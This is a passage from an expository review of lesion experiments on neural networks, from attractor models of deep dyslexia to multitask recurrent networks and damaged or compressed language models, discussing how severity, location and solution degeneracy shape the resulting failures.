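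Redundancy probably explains why so many networks lost no performance. The recurrent units received the same input as the fast units, so they could learn to do the whole task alone. Keskin points this out and suggests that the lesion would do more harm in a brain, where the pathways are less redundant. Most networks apparently learned to do without the fast units, but at least one came to depend on them, although neither its design nor its accuracy before the lesion distinguished it from the others.

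The lesion also did not predict the effect of training without the fast units. Of the 50 networks trained with them, 49 learned the task, compared with only 35 of 50 trained without them, although those 35 were about as accurate as the others. The fast units may have helped with learning and then become unnecessary. Keskin did not test whether any direct connection from input to output would have helped just as much, so the benefit may not come from their speed. Similarly, damage to FRANK's reflex pathway did little harm on most tasks, but a version trained without that pathway scored only 23.8 per cent on chain sequences ten times the training length, against 96.6 per cent for the full design. Thornton and colleagues suggest that training without a part leads to a different solution rather than the same solution minus that part.

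### How different are networks that perform equally well?

Researchers use the term solution degeneracy when networks do a task equally well but in different ways. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), several tasks produced qualitatively different solutions even when the networks shared all their training settings. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and the researchers could partly predict a network's class from its activity on the trained inputs. Experimenters might therefore be able to sort networks into types before damaging them.

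Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the largest measurement, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from movements. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts until all 50 reached the same low error, then measured how much the networks differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights.

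For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the comparison task, and measured how widely the errors varied between networks. For dynamics, they compared how each network's activity evolves over time. Comparing weights takes more care, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Unit 7 in one network may do the job of unit 31 in another. They therefore used the distance

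$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P \left\lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \right\rVert_F$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the recurrent weights of the two networks, and $P$ renumbers the units of the second. The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. The minimum picks the renumbering that makes the networks look most alike, and any distance that remains is a real difference in wiring.

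Huang and colleagues found that the answer to "how different are they?" depends on the level:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for complex or dense wiring | more alike | more alike | more alike |

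Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using what the random starting weights provide. The result for larger networks holds when feature learning is kept constant. Otherwise, widening a network can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics less alike.

Huang and colleagues performed no lesions, so applying their results to damage requires inference. The most direct inference is that "lesion unit 7" is not a repeatable experiment across networks. An experimenter has to define the lesion by something the networks share, such as a built-in component, a rank in connection strength, or a measured response. A second inference is that losses should agree better between large networks than between small ones. Schapiro and colleagues give a related reason to expect this. Small networks often spread information unevenly, so losing one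 unit can have a large effect peculiar to that network. They therefore used 400 hidden units instead of 64 when they removed whole units instead of connections.

Harder tasks make the networks' dynamics more alike, which should make the effects of damage more similar, but they also make the weights less alike, and lesions act on weights. Which of these matters more is an open question, and 50 networks per condition would be a very good set for testing it.

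In a plain-language account of *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or wiring penalties to researchers looking for a common mechanism, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning to those interested in individual differences. This advice is sensible, but networks may agree because the training method favours one solution rather than because the task requires it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that were each penalised for activity that could be predicted linearly from earlier networks. The new networks solved the same tasks without using fixed points to store information, and some did better than the standard ones under difficult new conditions. Lesion results that agree across 50 conventionally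 trained networks might therefore not hold for networks trained this way.

Some features recur more reliably than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures for a single task, but in most training runs the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest. The researchers conclude that several independently trained networks must be compared to tell such regularities from accidents of a single run. Lesion scores should be compared across networks for the same reason.

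### What severity predicts

Within one network, a lesion's severity predicts the effect of repeating that lesion on the same test, apart from noise in the scores. The average severity over many random lesions at the same dose is a reasonable forecast for another such lesion, and their spread gives the forecast's likely error. Predicting the effect of a larger dose is much riskier, because performance can collapse after a long range of doses that cause no loss. A single severity is not enough for that prediction, but a function fitted to many multi-lesions of that network may help.

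The whole distribution of losses across independently trained networks best predicts how much performance another network of the same design will lose. For Keskin's lesion, this means expecting no loss but allowing for a rare collapse, which is more useful than predicting the average loss of 0.021. The size of the loss on one task is a poor predictor of performance on another unless the experimenter already knows that both tasks depend on the damaged part in the same way, which is usually what the lesion was meant to find out.

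## Can equal losses come with different failures?

In the latch, reading the memory line as 0 and reading it as 1 caused errors on the same share of steps, but the errors were opposite. In a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody can list the possible failures beforehand, so researchers look for them by matching severity. They lesion one part of the network at increasing doses until overall accuracy falls to a chosen level, such as halfway between intact performance and chance. They do the same to another part, which may need a very different dose. Then they lesion each part many times at its own dose and compare the errors.

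Matching is necessary because heavier damage changes the errors by itself. In *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), more severe lesions of the reading networks made a larger share of the wrong answers unrelated to the correct word. An experimenter who compared a mild lesion of one part with a severe lesion of another could easily mistake this effect of severity for a difference between the parts. Experimenters usually match only averages, though, and the effects of individual lesions at the same dose still vary, with a 7-point spread in Thornton and colleagues' networks.

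### A network that reads words

The classic networks for this question model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Patients may make semantic errors, such as reading RIVER aloud as "ocean". Nearly all who do also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". Most earlier explanations needed damage in more than one place to account for both kinds of error.

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered a simpler explanation in *Lesioning an attractor network* (1991). According to Plaut and Shallice, the 1991 network converted the spelling of 40 short words into meanings. Its 28 letter units, each standing for one letter in one position, drove 40 intermediate units, which drove 68 meaning units. Each meaning unit stood for a feature such as "has legs". Feedback came mainly from 60 clean-up units, which received signals from the meaning units and sent signals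 back to them. The network had about 3,300 connections. It updated its units seven times for each word and learned all 40 words.

This feedback gave each word's meaning an attractor. CAT and COT look alike, so they first produce similar patterns in the meaning units, and the feedback then pulls each pattern toward its own meaning. The starting patterns that end up at a given meaning form its basin of attraction. Damage shifts the basins' boundaries, so the pattern for CAT may end up at the meaning of "cot", because the two words produce similar starting patterns, or at the meaning of "dog", because it is close to the meaning of "cat".

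A damaged network rarely produced an exact meaning, so Hinton and Shallice counted a word as its response if its output was close to that word's meaning (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and closer to it than to any other by at least 0.05. Otherwise they recorded no response. They called an error visual if the response shared a letter with the printed word, and semantic if both words came from the same category, such as animals or foods. Reading CAT as "rat" is both. If the network had picked wrong words at random, about 30 per cent of its errors would have been only visual, 12 per cent only semantic, 6 per cent both and 52 per cent neither.

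They then removed units, removed connections or added noise to the weights in each part of the network. They made ten random lesions of each type and tested all 40 words after each one. Visual, semantic and mixed errors were all more common, relative to unrelated errors, than chance would predict for almost every lesion location. The exception was the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, whose loss also did the least harm.

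Some mixed errors would occur by coincidence even if visual and semantic errors had separate causes. The expected number is

$$E_{both} = E_{vis}\,\frac{s}{1-s} + E_{sem}\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

where $E_{vis}$ and $E_{sem}$ are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, and $v = 0.36$ and $s = 0.18$ are the chances that two different words on the list are visually or semantically similar. With ten errors of each pure type, coincidence alone would add about eight mixed ones. The damaged networks made more than the expected number after every type of lesion except one, the removal of connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units.

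Lesions near the letter units produced relatively more visual errors, and lesions near the meaning units produced relatively more semantic ones. But even lesions confined to the clean-up loop produced more visual errors than expected by chance. A few errors of either type are therefore poor evidence of where the damage is, and an experimenter would need to compare the proportions over many errors.

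Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the network with other architectures, with another learning procedure, and with an added network that turned meanings into pronunciations. The mixture of errors still appeared as long as attractors operated downstream of the lesion. Most of their results average over lesions that left moderate accuracy instead of matching accuracy strictly, but the mixture was so general that this hardly matters. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports the same combination of errors without a lesion, both in people recognising degraded words and in an undamaged recurrent network given degraded input.

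### What the lesion's location changed

After two of Hinton and Shallice's lesions, the network read about the same number of words correctly, although one lesion removed all of a set of connections and the other removed only 30 per cent of a different set. For the words that got no response, Hinton and Shallice checked whether the pattern in the meaning units was still closest to the right category, and whether it was closest to the right word within that category.

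| | All connections from meaning to clean-up units removed | 30 per cent of connections from letter to intermediate units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Words read correctly | 40% | 35.3% |
| No response, but right category (chance 20%) | 91.7% | 48.3% |
| No response, but right word within category (chance 12.5%) | 87.5% | 49.0% |

The network without its clean-up connections still had most of the information about the words it failed to read, whereas the lesion near the letters removed about half of it. A five-point gap in accuracy can hardly explain so large a difference. Removing a whole set of connections involves no random selection, so the middle column describes a single lesion tested on 40 words. Its last two figures correspond to 22 and 21 of the 24 words without a response. The sample is small, but random patterns would have matched the right category for only about five of those words.

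Another difference was an accident. When Hinton and Shallice lesioned the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75 per cent of the food words but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. The difference was statistically significant, and in a patient it might have suggested that knowledge of foods is stored separately. The same lesion did not spare food words in a second network trained from different random weights.

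Deep dyslexic patients generally read concrete words such as TABLE better than abstract ones such as JUSTICE, although one patient, CAV, did the opposite. Plaut and Shallice trained a network in which concrete words had many more semantic features than abstract ones. The clean-up units helped more with concrete words, which had more active features, while abstract words relied more on the direct pathway from the letters. Lesions of the direct pathway therefore impaired reading of abstract words more, and severe lesions of the clean-up pathway impaired reading of concrete words more.

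The lesions that produced the reversal were severe, so location and severity changed together. Severity alone could account for the reversal only if equally severe lesions of the direct pathway also favoured abstract words. That seems unlikely given how the network works, but ruling it out requires comparing lesions matched for severity.

### Removing connections or distorting them

Two lesions can also damage the same connections in different ways. *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) uses this idea to explain why two groups of patients differ. People with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about words and objects, usually lose it across all categories. People who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, often know less about living things than about artefacts such as tools. Both diseases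 typically damage the front of the temporal lobes on both sides.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues used a recurrent network with separate groups of units for an object's name, its visual features and verbal facts about it, all connected in both directions to a central hub. Its task was to name objects from their visual features. When they set random weights to zero, naming declined about equally for animals and artefacts. When they added random noise to the weights, naming declined more for animals than for artefacts. The overall score falls as either type of damage increases, so the same score can occur with either pattern.

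They proposed that removing connections dims the stored patterns, whereas noise distorts them. Animals share many features and have few distinguishing ones, so a small distortion can turn one animal's pattern into another's. This is plausible, but Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) showed in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that it depends heavily on what the network has learned. They trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of 48 objects. One set came with the released software, and the other followed a template from an earlier paper on the same model. They damaged every copy ten times at each dose.

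| Damage | Objects from the software | Objects from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | no clear difference | artefacts worse |
| Noise added to weights | animals worse | animals slightly worse |
| Hub units removed | animals slightly worse | artefacts slightly worse |
| All weights scaled down | animals worse | artefacts worse |

Only noise had an effect in the same direction in both sets, and that effect was several times smaller in the template set. In both sets, animals resemble each other and have more features than artefacts, but the birds and mammals in the software's set have about 42 features each, against roughly 36 in the template's, and resemble one another more closely. Guest and colleagues got the same results from 20 different versions of the template set, so one unusual set of objects cannot explain the reversal.

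An experimenter who saw only that performance fell more on artefacts therefore could not tell whether the type of damage or the network's training was responsible. Guest and colleagues also damaged a recurrent network that modelled routine sequences of actions. Removing connections, removing units and adding noise had equivalent effects on this network, and only scaling down the weights had a different effect.

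### Double dissociation as a remedy

A double dissociation is the standard way to show that two failures differ in more than severity. If one lesion impairs task B more than task A, B may be more vulnerable to damage of any kind. A second lesion that impairs A more than B rules this out. Many neuropsychologists have gone further and taken a double dissociation as evidence that the tasks depend on separate modules.

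Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, objected to inferring separate modules from opposite deficits. In the reading network, damage to the direct pathway mainly impairs abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impairs concrete ones, yet neither type of word has its own module. Both pathways process every word, but abstract and concrete words rely on them to different degrees. Random damage to a single pathway could also produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite deficits might have damage in the same place.

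Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributed them to chance, as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random lesions impair two tasks equally on average, but that the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 200 lesions, about five will leave the score on task A at least 20 points higher than the score on task B, and about five will do the reverse. Someone who publishes only these extreme cases will report a double dissociation even though there is no underlying difference between the tasks.

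John Bullinaria partly defended the method. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examined the dissociations that follow damage to small networks trained on two tasks, and how these would scale up. Removing one unit from a small network can accidentally produce what looks like a specific deficit, which is why Schapiro and colleagues used more units. Bullinaria argued that these accidents fade in larger networks, and that a fully distributed network, in which all units contribute to everything, does not produce valid double dissociations. If he is right, a reliable double dissociation is still evidence of some internal division.

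This is compatible with Plaut's result, because a network with a direct pathway and a clean-up pathway is not fully distributed. The lesions revealed a real division between two stages of processing, and it would have been wrong to infer a module for abstract words.

*Can neuropsychological evidence inform connectionist modelling?* (Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton, 1995) used spelling as a test case for the worry that patients' deficits might reveal little about networks without rigid modules. Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, and that each inference from a deficit to a structure needs its own evidence. That seems right for patients, whose lesions nobody can repeat. In a network, experimenters can at least remove the problem of chance by comparing the average effect of many lesions at each site instead of two selected cases.

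### One strength for each damage, one fragility for each task

The strongest evidence that equal losses usually come with the same failures is from language models. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Transformers are not recurrent networks because their units do not feed back into one another, although they do take each word they generate as new input.

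Four types of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing units and removing whole layers. Three more were compression methods that engineers use to make models cheaper to run. Wang and Bagci tested 16 tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities and science questions, and asked for the answers in four formats. They chose doses so that every type of damage took a model through a similar range of average scores, and they set these doses using different questions from those in the final tests.

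They fitted the results with the formula

$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}$$

Here $c_m(d)$ is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps on measure $m$ (one task in one format) at dose $d$, or one minus the severity. It depends only on the strength of the damage, $h(d)$, which is the same for every measure, and the fragility of the measure, $n_m$, which is the same at every dose.

If the formula held exactly, and fragility were the same for all types of damage, any two types that caused the same average loss would also cause the same loss on each task. For example, if two tasks have fragilities of 0.5 and 2, damage of strength 0.7 leaves 70 per cent of performance on the first and 25 per cent on the second, an average of about 48 per cent. Both scores fall as the strength rises, so no other strength gives that average, and any damage that reduces the average to 48 per cent must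 produce the same two scores. A double dissociation would also be impossible, because the more fragile task would always lose more.

The formula was surprisingly accurate. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under one type of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with the order under another. The correlation between the orders under random damage and compression was 0.875. With one fragility per measure for all seven types of damage, the formula explained 72 to 82 per cent of the variation in a model's scores. Separate fits for each type explained 84 to 91 per cent, so the type of damage made a fairly small difference.

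Wang and Bagci also used each task's fragility under random damage to predict accuracy after compression. They estimated the strength of a compression method from four tasks, then predicted accuracy on the other 12. The typical error was 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 for a prediction that assumed every ability declines equally. Fragilities measured in other model families worked almost as well as the model's own. An error of 11 or 12 points is large, but two runs of the same random damage at the same dose differed by about as much.

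Much of the order in which tasks failed could be predicted from the intact model. Tasks failed earlier if the intact model had scored the correct answer only slightly above the best wrong one. Among capitals that a model initially got right, those that appeared less often in a large collection of text tended to be lost first. Writing an answer was more fragile than choosing one from a list, and writing it twice in a strict template was far more fragile than either. People with semantic dementia also lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and naming before recognition.

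Wang and Bagci limit their claim to short answers. On long answers, such as computer code or multi-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, fewer than the threshold of 12 they had set in advance. Under GPTQ, a compression method that stores the weights less precisely, the order in one model was almost unrelated to the order in another.

### Lesions of chosen components

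Other researchers have found different failures by damaging chosen parts of language models. They describe the failures in terms of aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia, it is fluent but makes little sense.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer. The component belonged either to attention, which brings in information from other words, or to the feed-forward part, which processes each word's position separately. Another language model checked the outputs for 21 symptoms.

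Attention and feed-forward lesions were nearly equal in severity without any adjustment, with at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of responses after attention lesions and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward lesions. Feed-forward lesions caused more unclear, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and word form. These differences remained when Roll and colleagues compared only lesions with a similar total number of symptoms, which makes this the best evidence among the component studies that similarly severe lesions can cause different failures.

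The attention and feed-forward profiles did differ, but only slightly. With each set of 21 symptom rates treated as a point in space, the two profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart, or less than one point per symptom on average. The distance rose to 8 points when the lesion removed the whole component. The failures also varied by layer. Lesions in early layers disproportionately disrupted grammar and meaning, while lesions in later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word form.

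Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose their targets differently. They trained a model further on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, identified the components that contributed most to that training, and disabled up to a few per cent of these in the original model. The resulting decline was more systematic and more like aphasia than after random lesions of the same size. But removing important components probably does more damage than removing equally many random ones, so some of the contrast could come from severity. A fairer control would increase the random lesion until the scores were equal.

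*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search for lesions that produce particular types of aphasic speech. The researchers trained a classifier to tell several types of aphasic speech from normal speech and from the garbled text of a broken model. They ranked a model's attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) by the effect of silencing each one. They then silenced more and more heads until the classifier recognised the target type in the model's answer, and restored any heads that did not need to be silenced. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and target, including 11 of 14 for Broca's aphasia and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers.

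These lesions prove that one model can fail in very different ways. How common such failures are remains unknown because the search selected each lesion for its outcome, just as a search through Juola and Plunkett's bell curve would pick out the tails. The heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped a good deal, which is evidence against cleanly separate sets of heads for grammar and meaning.

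### Does random against targeted damage explain the disagreement?

Two of Wang and Bagci's random lesions, adding noise and zeroing weights, affected both attention and feed-forward weights in every layer. If one task depends on attention and another on the feed-forward part, such scattered damage will impair both tasks, and only a lesion confined to one part can separate them. Gall objected to slicing the brain for the same reason.

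Whether damage produces different failures may depend more on how confined it is than on whether it is random or targeted. Two of the compression methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, choose carefully which weights to remove, but they remove them from every layer, and the tasks still failed in nearly the usual order. Roll and colleagues zeroed random weights within one component of one layer and found different symptoms.

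The evidence that confining damage to part of the network matters is mixed. Wang and Bagci silenced random units only in the feed-forward part, leaving attention intact. The formula fitted this damage about as well as it fitted noise or zeroed weights, and the tasks failed in much the same order. Confining damage to the feed-forward part is therefore not enough to change the order in which the short tasks fail, at least when the damage is spread over many layers. Removing whole layers leaves the other layers untouched, and the formula generally fitted this damage less well than it fitted the other random lesions, as we would expect if confining damage to particular layers matters.

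The studies also measured different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. Wang and Bagci scored short answers as right or wrong, whereas the aphasia studies mostly examined longer passages of free text. Two models can fail the same tasks in the same order and still make different kinds of errors in their writing. The order of failures that Wang and Bagci found also did not hold for longer answers.

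The results also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A correlation of 0.90 is compatible with the small differences that Roll and colleagues found. Their lesions produced similar overall symptom profiles in different model families, much as Wang and Bagci's tasks had similar fragilities.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could damage only the attention components of a model, only the feed-forward ones, or both in proportion, adjusting the dose each time until the average score was the same. They would then give all three damaged models Wang and Bagci's short tasks and the longer writing tests. Wang and Bagci already tested feed-forward damage on the short tasks by silencing units, so the main gap there is damage confined to attention. If the order of the short tasks changed with the damaged component, the explanation would be that the damage was confined, whereas if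 only the writing results differed, it would be the choice of test.

The same experiment would be worth doing in recurrent networks, where the result could well be different. Feedback spreads the effect of a confined lesion, so lesions at different sites should cause more similar failures. Hinton and Shallice's network fits that expectation, since lesions almost anywhere produced both visual and semantic errors. But feedback did not erase the differences between sites, since two nearly matched lesions in that network differed in the information they left behind.

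## Do lesions of groups of units show what each group does?

Hinton and Shallice could choose where to lesion because their network had separate sets of letter, meaning and clean-up units. Most trained recurrent networks have no such predefined sets. Any unit may connect to any other, and training determines what each one does. Experimenters therefore group units by their activity, silence one group at a time, and see which abilities decline.

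Lesioning groups of units works best in a network trained on several tasks, because each lesion then gives a performance loss for every task. These losses all come from the same weights, unlike those in the FRANK comparison, where each task had its own networks.

### How to find a group and silence it

Yang and colleagues studied networks of this kind in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019). In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) used similar tasks with a network of 256 spiking neurons. There were 12 tasks, made up of six types with one version for each of two input channels. In some, the network determined whether a noisy signal averaged more or less than 0.5, or which of two pulses separated by a delay was larger. In others, it reproduced the strength of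 a signal, either promptly or after a delay. A separate set of inputs indicated the current task.

They found and lesioned the groups in five steps:

1. Run the intact network on many trials of every task, and record each neuron's average firing rate in each trial.
2. Put the rates in a table with one row per neuron, and divide everything by the largest entry.
3. Sort the neurons into clusters so that neurons with similar rows end up together.
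4. Silence one cluster by setting to zero every weight that its neurons send to the output or to other neurons.
5. Test the damaged network on all 12 tasks, restore the weights, and go on to the next cluster.

For the third step they used a standard method called k-means, which looks for the clusters that minimise

$$J = \sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert f_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

where $f_i$ is the row of rates for neuron $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the average row in cluster $C_k$. The experimenter has to choose the number of clusters, and a different number can split a group or merge two.

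Other researchers cluster units by how much their activity varies during each task instead of by their average activity. Neither quantity measures a unit's importance. In the set-reset latch, for example, the inverter outputs 1 at every step of a test that contains sets and holds but no resets. Its variance is zero, so clustering by variance would class it as uninvolved, yet fixing it at 0 makes the latch forget every stored 1. Conversely, a unit's activity can vary a lot while its outgoing weights are too weak to affect anything. Clustering therefore provides only candidate groups, and researchers have to lesion them to test whether they matter.

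### A shared cluster and two specialised ones

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) studied networks of 256 units that learned to choose the most valuable offer, and clustered the units by variance. Each network learned five tasks. In the standard task, it chose between quantities of two goods. The risky task added probabilities, the bundles task offered combinations of goods, and the ternary task offered three goods. In the sequential task, the two offers appeared one after the other, so the network had to remember the first.

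Four fifths of the units were excitatory and the rest inhibitory. Battista and colleagues clustered the two kinds separately and found much the same clusters in both: one active in all five tasks, one specialised for the ternary task and one specialised for the sequential task. Silencing the cluster active in all tasks severely impaired performance on every task. Silencing either specialised cluster impaired performance on its own task but left the others largely intact.

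Battista and colleagues made these lesions in only one representative network. They should ideally be repeated in the other 19, because only one of Keskin's 20 networks collapsed. Activity followed a similar pattern in all 20 of Battista and colleagues' networks, with the sequential task differing from the other four. This makes the lesion results more likely to generalise, but it doesn't show that lesions would have similar effects in every network.

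Battista and colleagues also grouped units more narrowly, by what they signalled, such as the value of an offer or the choice itself, and silenced each type in the risky task. Silencing inhibitory units that signalled the choice reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory units that signalled it. This is because excitatory units for one option drive inhibitory units for the same option, which suppress the excitatory units for the other option. The whole loop compares the options, so it would be a mistake to assign the comparison to whichever type of unit reduces accuracy most when silenced.

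### A task or a computation?

The five tasks can't show whether the "sequential cluster" serves only the sequential task. That was the only task that required the network to hold a value in memory, so lesioning a cluster that holds values for any purpose would produce the same loss on each task as lesioning a cluster that serves only the sequential task.

These are different claims, and they predict different things. If the cluster holds values in memory, silencing it should also impair a new task that needs memory, however little else the two tasks have in common. To test this, the experimenter needs tasks that share some requirements and differ in others. Suppose a network must respond either toward a stimulus or away from it, and either at once or after a delay. Complete and specific lesions would then give these rows:

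| What the lesioned cluster does | Toward, at once | Away, at once | Toward, delayed | Away, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces delayed responses | intact | intact | impaired | impaired |
| Reverses the direction | intact | impaired | intact | impaired |
| Serves only the last task | intact | intact | intact | impaired |

With only the first and last tasks, all three rows would be identical.

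A dynamical motif is a piece of dynamics that a network reuses across tasks. For example, any task that requires remembering a direction can use an attractor that stores one. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes a set of 15 tasks on which trained networks develop such motifs. The network receives four noisy sensory inputs, a signal to hold still, and one input per task to indicate which task is current. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial, such as the delay or the response, and change abruptly between phases, so researchers can find the fixed points for each phase separately.

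*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* combines this kind of analysis with lesions. In one of its six examples, silencing a cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The intact network stored a direction as a position on a ring of stable states. At first, the ring lay in a part of the activity space where the readout's weighted sum cancelled, so the stored direction did not reach the output. When it was time to respond, the ring rotated so that the direction could reach the output, and the lesion disrupted this rotation.

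In two memory tasks, one with responses toward the stimulus and one with responses away from it, lesioning the cluster markedly changed the fixed points and the path of the activity during the response, but not while the stimulus was present. The timing of these changes narrows down the cluster's function and suggests that it did not hold the direction during the delay. An experimenter with only the final scores, which don't show this timing, might have concluded that it did.

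Another cluster's activity varied most in tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Silencing it had little effect on the dynamics when the response was toward the stimulus. These examples show that some clusters correspond to a reusable computation, but because they were selected, they don't show that every cluster in such a network has such a clear function.

A motif also affects how to interpret a row's average. Suppose silencing a cluster reduces performance to chance on every task that needs it and leaves the others intact. Its average severity is 0.1 if one task in ten needs it and 0.6 if six do. The cluster does the same thing in both cases, but the average is larger in the second because the experimenter included more tasks that need it, much as the latch's losses depended on the proportion of holds.

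Battista and colleagues also have some evidence on reuse from networks without lesions. They trained separate networks on a single task each and tested them on the others without further training. Networks trained on the ternary task did the standard and risky tasks accurately, while networks trained on the standard task failed badly on the sequential one. This fits the lesion results if the ternary task needs the shared computation plus a way to represent a third option, and the sequential task needs memory that the standard task doesn't require. It is still unknown whether the sequential cluster would serve a second memory task, and adding one to the training would settle it.

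### Removing a cluster and keeping only that cluster

Lesioning a cluster tests whether it is necessary, by showing whether the network can do a task without it. This doesn't show whether the cluster is sufficient to do the task without the rest of the network. Pugavko and colleagues tested both. To test sufficiency, they kept only one cluster's outgoing connections, so it received nothing from the other clusters. The cluster still had the network's inputs and its own internal connections.

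The two results together say more than either alone:

| | The cluster alone can do the task | The cluster alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The network fails without it** | It does most of the work | It supplies something essential but needs other units |
| **The network manages without it** | Other units can do the same job | It may contribute little, or have a substitute |

The latch's inverter belongs at the top right. If the inverter's output is stuck at 0, the latch cannot hold a 1, but an inverter alone stores nothing.

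In the spiking network, the effect of silencing a cluster depended on the task. When the network had to reproduce the strength of a signal from the first channel after a delay, cluster 13 was among the most influential, and silencing it disrupted performance. In the simplest version of the same task, silencing different clusters impaired performance about equally. A cluster could also matter a lot for a task on one input channel and much less for the same task on the other, which makes it difficult to match each cluster to a computation.

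Silencing cluster 1, which contained the neurons that responded most broadly across tasks, caused the largest loss on nearly every task. Cluster 1 also performed better on its own than the other clusters did. Pugavko and colleagues call its performance satisfactory only in comparison with the others, so this doesn't establish that cluster 1 was sufficient for any task. The paper also contradicts itself on one task, citing it both as an example of cluster 1's influence and as the only exception to it.

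Size could explain some of cluster 1's importance. Broadly responding neurons formed the larger of the network's two main groups, so this cluster may have had more neurons than most. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this. If that did as much damage to the same tasks, the clustering would not help explain the damage.

Feedback makes the test of sufficiency harder to interpret. The uniform network from earlier, in which every unit excites every other equally, can store a 1 only if the weights coming into each unit add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1.5, removing either half of the units leaves each remaining unit with only 0.75 and the memory disappears, so each half is necessary but not sufficient. If they add up to 2.5, each remaining unit has 1.25 and the half can hold an activity of about 0.71 on its own, which makes either half sufficient and neither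 necessary.

The units in this example all do the same thing, so neither result reveals any specialisation. A cluster can fail in isolation because it cannot do the relevant computation, or because it has lost the general excitation that kept its units working. Supplying the missing excitation as a constant input would help to distinguish these explanations. If the cluster then did the task, it had needed only constant excitation from the other clusters.

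### Training a network to divide its work

The studies described so far looked for divisions that happened to arise during training. Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026), in *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, deliberately produced a division, so they knew where to look for it. Before training, they split the 100 units of each GRU network into two groups of 50. The network received the sum of signals from two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler systems, and had to separate them. Each of its two outputs could draw on all 100 units.

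Training minimised

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda_I\,\hat I(g_1; g_2) + \lambda_{reg}\,L_{reg}$$

The first term is the error on the task, and the last penalises large weights. The middle term estimates the mutual information between groups $g_1$ and $g_2$, which is how much can be learned about one group's activity from the other's. The formula does not assign either group to a particular signal, but in the trained networks one group's activity mostly followed the Lorenz output and the other's mostly followed the Rössler output. Control networks trained without the middle term had no such division.

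For each output, Tomoda and Yamaguti called the group that correlated more strongly with it "primary". They then held up to 20 randomly chosen units in one group at zero, repeated this with 20 different draws, and measured accuracy by $R^2$. This is 1 for a perfect output and 0 for one no better than a constant at the signal's average. The gap is $R^2$ after damage to the non-primary group minus $R^2$ after equal damage to the primary group. With 20 units removed, the average gaps were:

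| | Lorenz output | Rössler output |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to differentiate | 0.878 | 0.211 |
| Controls | 0.043 | 0.014 |

In the differentiated networks, removing two fifths of the primary group ruined the Lorenz output, while removing the same number of units from the other group left it nearly intact. In the controls, damaging either group impaired the output to almost the same, intermediate degree. For the Rössler output, the difference between lesioning the two groups of the differentiated networks was much smaller, though still clearly larger than in the controls. The same kind of lesion in the same networks therefore distinguished the groups' roles sharply for the Lorenz output but less clearly for the Rössler output.

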